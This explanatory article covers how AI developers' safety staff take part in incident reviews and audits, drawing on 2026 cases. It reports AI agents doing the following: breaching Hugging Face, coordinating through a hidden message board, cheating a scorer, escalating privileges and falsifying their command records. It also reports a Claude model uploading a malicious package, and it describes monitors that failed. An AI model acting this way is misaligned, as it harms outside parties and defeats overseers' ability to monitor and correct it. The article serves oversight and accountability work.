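# The role of internal safety staff in incident reviews and audits at AI developers

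## What are incident reviews and audits at AI developers, and who can take part in them?

AI developers train models that write code, browse the web and operate other software, and occasionally a model does something its developer did not intend. An incident review is the developer's own examination of what happened, why, and what should change. An audit checks the developer's practices or claims against a stated standard, and can take place without an incident. Employees take part in both. People disagree about how large a role the developer's safety staff should have, because they often know the model best but their own work may also be at stake.

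An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted against its developer's intentions in a way that could have caused harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a narrower definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Developers have reason to review both incidents and hazards.

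Several cases from 2026 illustrate this work. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic eventually counted four such incidents. An outside partner had built all the tests, and according to the prompts Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

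### Who leads, who pays, who sees the evidence

An incident review belongs to the developer from end to end. The part of it that traces the event back to the conditions that produced it goes by the name of root cause analysis. In an independent investigation, people who do not work for the developer lead. Internal auditors are employees, but they answer to the board; external auditors come from another organisation. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period, with access to some internal systems and staff. Contracts and laws vary, but the usual arrangements look like this:

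| | Who leads | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident review | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer's staff, plus anyone they invite | The developer, if it chooses to or the law requires it |
| Independent investigation | Outsiders | The developer, a government or the investigators' own funders | The investigators, as far as an agreement or a law lets them | The investigators, often within confidentiality terms |
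| Internal audit | Employees who answer to the board | The developer | The auditors | Usually nobody: the report goes to the board and management |
| External audit | An outside firm or body | Usually the developer | The auditors, within an agreed scope | Depends on the contract or the law |
| Embedded assessment | An outsider working on the inside | The developer or the assessor's own funders | The assessor, in part | Depends on the terms of the placement |

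Even when outsiders lead an investigation, the developer may fund it, and the developer's staff nearly always collect the evidence. Anthropic reviewed its incidents itself and also signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks. Anthropic's original scan had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude could also reach the internet. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR. Preparing evidence for outsiders therefore corrected the company's own count, which supports using outside investigators but also shows how much METR depends on the people who assemble its evidence.

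### Safety staff and the three lines

Internal safety staff are the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce risks from the developer's models: alignment researchers (who work on making models act as their developers intend), evaluators, and the teams that monitor models in use. Other employees also take part in incident reviews, and they ask different questions. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside machines installed it. A security engineer would ask how the test machine could reach the internet, and would close that route. A lawyer would ask whom the company must notify, and whether the review's papers are covered by legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from disclosure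 to courts and opponents. A product manager would ask whether the version that customers use could do the same, and an internal auditor would ask whether the company had followed its own rules for running such tests. A safety researcher would ask why the model carried on when it had good evidence that the machines were real.

Many of the terms for classifying these people come from the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which divides an organisation's work on risk. People in first-line roles deliver the product or service and manage its risks. People in second-line roles provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance independent of management. The lines describe roles rather than departments, and one person may hold both first- and second-line roles.

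Safety researchers at an AI developer often do both first-line and second-line work. The IIA wrote its Three Lines Model for organisations of every kind, so applying it to these researchers takes some interpretation, though not much. A researcher does first-line work when designing training meant to make a model careful, because that helps build the product. Testing the finished model and arguing against its release is second-line work. Anthropic's account of its incidents covers both the alignment training that shaped Claude's behaviour and the pre-release audits, which did not indicate misalignment this severe. Anyone who worked on either and then reviews the incident faces a self-review threat, the risk that people judge their own work too kindly.

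Changing reporting lines can only partly solve this problem. In the paper that set out the model, the IIA accepted that second-line staff might report directly to the board, but held that they are still "never fully independent from management". Internal auditors protect their independence by declining to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. A safety team that trained or tested an AI model could not meet that condition for an incident involving it.

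The IIA has since revised the model in a new statement, released on 8 July 2026 according to its *Statements of Position*. The statement replaces the earlier paper and asks for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk specialist Norman Marks says the new second line is so broad that he cannot tell who is outside it. He notes that information security both runs controls and advises on them. He also doubts that the model changes any decision a board or senior manager would make. That seems too harsh for AI developers, because the model is relevant to deciding whether a safety team's sign-off on a review can count as an independent check. The model also doesn't require auditors to isolate themselves from safety staff. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) warns that independence from management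 "does not mean complete isolation".

### Six roles in a review

"Taking part" in a review can mean very different things. A member of staff can have any of six roles:

1. A witness tells the reviewers what they saw, did or warned about, and when.
2. A technical investigator retrieves the logs, reruns the model and tests explanations.
3. A contact for outsiders finds documents, arranges access and answers questions for an external investigator or assessor.
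4. A reviewer of the draft reads the report before it goes out and looks for errors, omissions and details that ought to stay confidential.
5. A decision-maker settles the scope of the review, its conclusions, or what the company does about them.
6. An owner of the fixes makes the changes and answers for whether they work.

These six roles differ greatly in how much power they give over the result. A witness contributes knowledge but has no control over the conclusion. The decision-maker can have full control over it, even with little knowledge of the model. The contact for outsiders can determine which transcripts an investigator learns about, although the post looks clerical. In a small team, one researcher could easily hold four of the six roles.

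Whether someone has a conflict of interest also depends on their role in the review. Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk. Whoever built the monitors is an excellent witness to how they failed and probably the best person to be responsible for fixing them, but would be a poor choice as sole judge of whether the failure was foreseeable.

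### What an incident leaves behind

A model's misbehaviour leaves a great deal of evidence, most of it on the developer's own machines. The transcript records everything that went into the model and came out. It usually includes a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. Logs record what the model did with tools such as a browser or a command line. The developer also has the training data and a record of how it changed the model between versions. The model itself is evidence too, since an investigator can run it again.

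Ezell and colleagues connect this material to the causes it can help identify. Borrowing from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, they sort causes into three kinds. System factors are choices in the model's training and design. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information the model encounters. Cognitive errors are the model's failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, though the term does not imply that a model thinks as people do. Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. Reasoning traces and records of the model's actions can help identify all three kinds of cause, while change logs are relevant only to system factors and tool information only to contextual factors.

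Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. The public record shows that an attacker could plant text where Copilot would read it, and that the software around the model failed to filter the email or catch the outgoing data. It does not show whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's wishes, or recognised that they came from elsewhere and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the reasoning traces, the intermediate prompts and the history of Copilot's defences.

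Some of this evidence soon disappears. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation needs them. Rerunning the incident also requires the same model version and surrounding software, and perhaps access to the model's internals.

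Interpreting the evidence is hard even for people who have all of it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude, rather than a person, reviewed. The Mythos 5 transcript alone contains nearly 1,900 actions. Reviewers need to know which logs exist, which test environments could reach the internet, and what ordinary behaviour looks like in the logs. Causes in training can be even harder to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company's best guess was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the flattery. An outsider without the list of changes would have been very unlikely to form that hypothesis.

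This is a stronger reason for insiders to do the technical work than for them to make the final judgment. Ezell and colleagues find that developers have the most complete information, but that the developers' methods of analysis are mostly unpublished and follow no common standard. No outsider validates the results, and developers have little incentive to share some of them. Regulators can demand the information but may lack the expertise to use it.

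### Why a bad action does not reveal its cause

Once reviewers know what a model did, they still have to explain why. This work is called model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the subject, starts with the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and meant to speed up the program, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs a much more expensive fix. The post calls a bad action misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising it.

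The post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion and blackmailed the people threatening it in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a sentence urging the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals. Some of the explanations are still worrying, such as a model being so eager to finish the job that it discounted the risks.

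In *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, investigators read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then change the model's environment to see whether its behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. In one case study, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a code library, but errors already in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. If the motive was to avoid effort, Kimi should bypass the block less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If Kimi also knew it was doing wrong, it might try to hide the shortcut, for instance by choosing a narrow review that would miss it. It never did so more often than in honest runs. The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though the second test could have missed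 it. There is no known correct answer to check a model's motives against, so the standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

That work takes time, and it is possible only if someone saved the transcript and a snapshot of the files. Even then, if the model interacted with live outside services, nobody may be able to replay the incident exactly.

The ten cases all moved from alarm to reassurance, but Anthropic's inquiry moved from reassurance to alarm. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation and so seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. The company later withdrew that interpretation. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of its tools one at a time, those copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model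 had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from pursuing its original plan.

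Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words. It blames the error on the hurry to disclose. The people who gave the first account had the best access of anyone, but they still accepted a convenient explanation until they ran further experiments. The company also searched its training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of the biased reasoning, and found no definitive root cause.

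## What part did OpenAI's safety staff play in the Hugging Face inquiry, and what happened to three of them?

From 7 July 2026 OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. Roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken that way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some with impossible tasks noticed that they could leave messages for one another in the cache of Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files this way, many about how to trick the test's automated scorer. On 11 July one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon about 700 had joined the attack, and by the next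 morning they had reached private repositories and database records. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

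OpenAI ran the incident review itself. In its first post on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the work and promised a technical report. It also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its understanding of what the models had done. On 29 July it agreed to a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

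### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because their first two drafts raised doubts about the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to explain how it had put the datasets together, and again on 15 and 16 August to give them a fuller set.

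For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. That search would tend to miss agents that spent their time on the message board planning other ways to cheat. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the name of the board itself and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their final dataset of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although most of the transcripts were missing small pieces.

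The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. That question was fair, and the impossible tasks do explain a lot, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the benchmark.

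The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover. The agreement left out three items on that list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

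The outside investigators had no mandate to ask how someone at OpenAI decided that a repair to Artifactory was good enough, though that decision matters a great deal for judging the company's staff. By 26 June, agents had gained full administrator access to Artifactory and were leaving each other messages there. Their traffic knocked the server out on 4 July, which triggered a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, and approved a restart on 7 July. Within a day, the agents were exchanging messages again.

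The cut-off date also weakened some of the evidence that was in scope. Between 13 and 19 July, agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by the end they had administrator permissions on the machines that ran Artifactory. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, so an agent could have edited or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. They had no transcripts of the later compromise, so they could not check.

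OpenAI paid the investigators nothing, in line with METR's standard policy, but gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version given to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty such quotations in the public version, citing its intellectual property. The investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text.

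They needed the free use because nobody could have read the material unaided. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the team had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It once missed a large amount of data for a chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy reviewed the episode and suggested that the first copy may have made it sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. Sol had also taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were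 not confident that they would have caught any.

The other 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident. These measures are easy to defend, since the model had just broken into another company, but they also ruled out replay experiments like those Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5. The account of the agents' motives is therefore based on what they wrote while they worked.

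### What OpenAI's staff contributed

The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask employees for data and explanations of it. It also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. Together, OpenAI employees held all six possible roles in a review, though the public record identifies only a few individuals.

| Role | Who held it in the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Witness | The researchers who described the models' earlier behaviour to METR's team |
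| Technical investigator | OpenAI's own investigators, including Mikita Balesni by his account |
| Contact for outsiders | Tomek Korbak, METR's technical point of contact |
| Reviewer of the draft | People at OpenAI who redacted the outsiders' report and commented on it |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's leaders, who settled the scope and the access |
| Owner of the fixes | OpenAI, outside the scope of the METR and Redwood work |

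Korbak and Balesni described their roles in the inquiry in an open letter they later published with a third colleague, Jasmine Wang. Both Korbak and Balesni were safety researchers who had worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. They were natural choices for the inquiry because investigators had to reconstruct the incident from chains of thought.

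The staff supplied some information that was not in the transcripts. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on the board. This was a serious lead on the cause of the incident, but the outside investigators could not follow it up because it was beyond the scope of their inquiry.

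OpenAI's other contributions were more routine but hard to replace. An OpenAI researcher worked with the team on the 18.8 million cache entries that did not look like messages and confirmed that they were not messages. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 agent actions, which the team used to test its method for dating the rest. The outside team had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

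OpenAI's safety staff disagreed about how much outsiders should see. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes friction inside the company over the scope of METR's work. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep third parties from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he raised concerns that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI then allowed a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. He had already argued for giving METR more access than OpenAI wanted to give, which an investigator would welcome but which might well lead an employer worried about its secrets to distrust him.

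### Two reports on one day

OpenAI published its own, much broader account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August, the same day the outsiders published theirs. In it, OpenAI set out to reconstruct what the agents did, explain why the existing safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. OpenAI calls the main model IM1, according to Underhill (2026) in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, while Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model".

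OpenAI's report was in some respects harder on the company than the one by METR and Redwood. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI also found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident, and that alignment had failed as much as security had. The METR and Redwood team could hardly have reached those conclusions, because their agreement excluded the safeguards and most of the earlier history from their review.

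OpenAI read METR and Redwood's report before publication, commented on it and made redactions. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. CrowdStrike and other advisers engaged by OpenAI validated key findings. METR and Redwood therefore did not check the parts of OpenAI's report that bear most on the company's conduct, though OpenAI says in the report that their work informed its analysis.

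### How independent was it?

Critics object to calling the METR and Redwood work independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, selected the first transcripts, supplied the model that read them and could redact what it wanted to keep private. It also decides whom to invite next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions.

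In its defence, the inquiry produced findings that a company report alone would probably not have shown. The outside investigators found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate any flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on such a check. Early coverage had given a simpler motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, for instance, described the agents' goal as stealing the test solutions. Anyone who plans to use transcripts as evidence also needs to know the team's finding that agents had deliberately falsified the record of some of their commands in about 7% of transcripts, all in small and obvious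 tests.

It's impossible to say how much of this OpenAI would have published unprompted. The clearest evidence that the outside investigators were useful is that the company produced the fuller set of data after they had written down what was wrong with the smaller one. But the episode also supports the critics, because under the original plan the investigators would have left after two days, having seen a little over a fifth of the transcripts they eventually used, and only OpenAI's goodwill brought them back. Outsiders wrote the report and reached their own conclusions, but its scope and their access to evidence depended on OpenAI.

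The public took notice anyway. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, told the Journal that METR's report had shocked him. He resigned days later and publicly warned about the danger of AI.

### Three dismissals

The investigation that led OpenAI to dismiss three safety researchers was about a leak, not the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as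 the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats were set to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

Greenblatt's several roles make the affair hard to interpret. During the summer he had drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and he had publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He then read OpenAI's logs as a contractor for METR, which has since hired him. A message to him from an OpenAI researcher could have been part of the inquiry, part of the campaign over model designs, or neither, and if the chat deleted itself, there is no record to check. Greenblatt denies giving confidential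 information to The Information, and all three researchers deny giving any to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's first statement did not name the three. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI continued to describe them as a group, but the allegations differ from person to person.

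Korbak's case is the most closely tied to the inquiry. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. By his account, nobody told him what he had said or when, or gave him anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprinted. He told the Journal he was accused of using "unsanctioned channels". He had talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its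 agents' thinking.

Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the complaint against him seems to concern other work. He was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable, and he had helped write a proposal much like Greenblatt's. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it. He wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He and Korbak both say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages.

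Public accounts don't connect Wang's case to Signal or METR. The Indian Express reports that all three investigated the attack, but KJZZ puts the number at two, and the letter doesn't mention Wang investigating it. She helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and she campaigned for slower AI development. OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that the executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. She also says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. The OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". If so, OpenAI must object to something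 Wang did with the access, but it has not said publicly what.

### The letter and the reply

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies responsible for safety. They denied being the source of The Information's story and pointed out that it had damaged their own work on limiting designs that people cannot monitor. That is a reasonable argument about motive, though it does not rule out that they mishandled information in some other way. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and let safety researchers continue to talk openly with outside organisations. They also asked for clear written rules on how staff may work with those organisations.

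OpenAI replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said the company would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. They agreed that the industry should preserve monitorability and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The note does not address the request for written rules. Later that month, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company cited a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details.

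OpenAI and the researchers agree that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, that chats with an outside researcher took place on Signal, and that Wang had access to the executive's email. They disagree most sharply about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues write of the Hugging Face inquiry that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be true if the company had clear rules about confidential information in general but none about what METR's contact could tell METR, or through which app. They also disagree about the motive. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

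OpenAI has not published the facts that could settle these disputes, including the policies it relied on, the information it believes the three mishandled, and details of the further breach of trust it mentions. The letter refers to rumours about a memo to the board, which the three say nobody raised with them. It is unclear whether OpenAI identified The Information's source.

The main weakness in OpenAI's position is that, by the researchers' account, it has not explained its reasons even to them. Balesni publicly invited the company to send him any specific concerns. Its public silence doesn't prove a pretext, since employers often keep personnel matters private and the details might reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. The researchers' prominence as critics also doesn't show that they lost their jobs because of their criticism. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's warm words about the letter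 prove little, because the company would have said much the same whether or not it meant them.

Korbak's dismissal bears most directly on incident reviews, because the contact for outsiders has to share information with them and OpenAI says it dismissed him for mishandling information. Unless the company can say exactly what he was allowed to share, the next person in that job will have good reason to share as little as possible. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties, but this is his secondhand account of what they told him.

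The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked him to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight exists.

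## What do developers' own rules say about who investigates an incident and who checks the result?

OpenAI already had a written procedure for AI incidents when its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) outlines this procedure and explains how the company meets a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no procedure for investigating incidents, but it has much more detailed rules for checking Anthropic's claims about its models' risks. Neither document settles who should judge an incident when the company's own leaders made some of the decisions behind it.

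### OpenAI's response teams

Under OpenAI's procedure, the company can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the damage and establish the incident's root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then makes longer-term fixes and, "if needed", holds a retrospective to record lessons and follow up on unfinished actions.

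The outline doesn't identify who sits on the response teams, who approves their findings or who decides whether a retrospective is needed. The full AI Safety Incident Response Plan may include these details. An employee can start the process by raising an alarm, but the published text gives safety staff no right to join the investigation or read its results.

The optional retrospective is the weakest part of this design. People trying to stop an incident have to find its cause quickly and have little time to ask whether earlier decisions were sound. In the Hugging Face case, one such decision was the 7 July approval to restart evaluations, days after agents had taken over the server that supplied their software. OpenAI did carry out a full review of that attack, which another company had already made public. An incident that nobody outside the company noticed might get only the response team's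 hurried review.

The Safety Advisory Group, one of two more senior bodies with a say in safety at OpenAI, consists of company leaders from several departments. It oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, and recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can advise OpenAI to release a model, strengthen its protections or delay it, but AiNews reports that the company's leadership makes the final decision. These duties concern releases, and the group has no stated role in investigating incidents. It would be an awkward choice for that role because its members work for the executives who accept or reject its advice, and because it would be reviewing its own recommendation if safeguards it had recommended failed.

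The Safety and Security Committee is in a better position, because its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and do not answer to the executives. OpenAI had the committee oversee the Hugging Face review, but the published rules did not require that. They commit OpenAI only to presenting material changes to the framework to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees risk for the purposes of EU law. No published rule sets how serious an incident must be before it reaches the committee. When an incident does reach it, the committee depends on what the response teams have found and chosen to pass on.

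OpenAI's internal structure has also changed since May. The framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. In August OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Those groups may do the work just as well, but staff need to know before the next incident who has inherited each duty.

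### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI gave its safety staff a more definite role after the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

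This is a real improvement because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a run. A safety researcher no longer has to show that the run is dangerous to interrupt it. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring, which had focused on training runs and on the internal use of its most advanced models and did not cover every run with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

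OpenAI's expectation that staff will stop the work does not extend to the review that follows. It is also weaker than a guarantee that no executive can restart the work. OpenAI does not explain what happens when the safety team wants to pause a run and the research team is sure that the alarm is false. The company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* said the bigger test was whether that revision would turn emergency measures into permanent requirements.

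Staff who help with a review must also follow OpenAI's general rules of conduct. The company's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as examples of misconduct. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it had clear policies when it dismissed Korbak and his colleagues, but it doesn't show what Korbak was allowed to tell METR.

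### When OpenAI tells others

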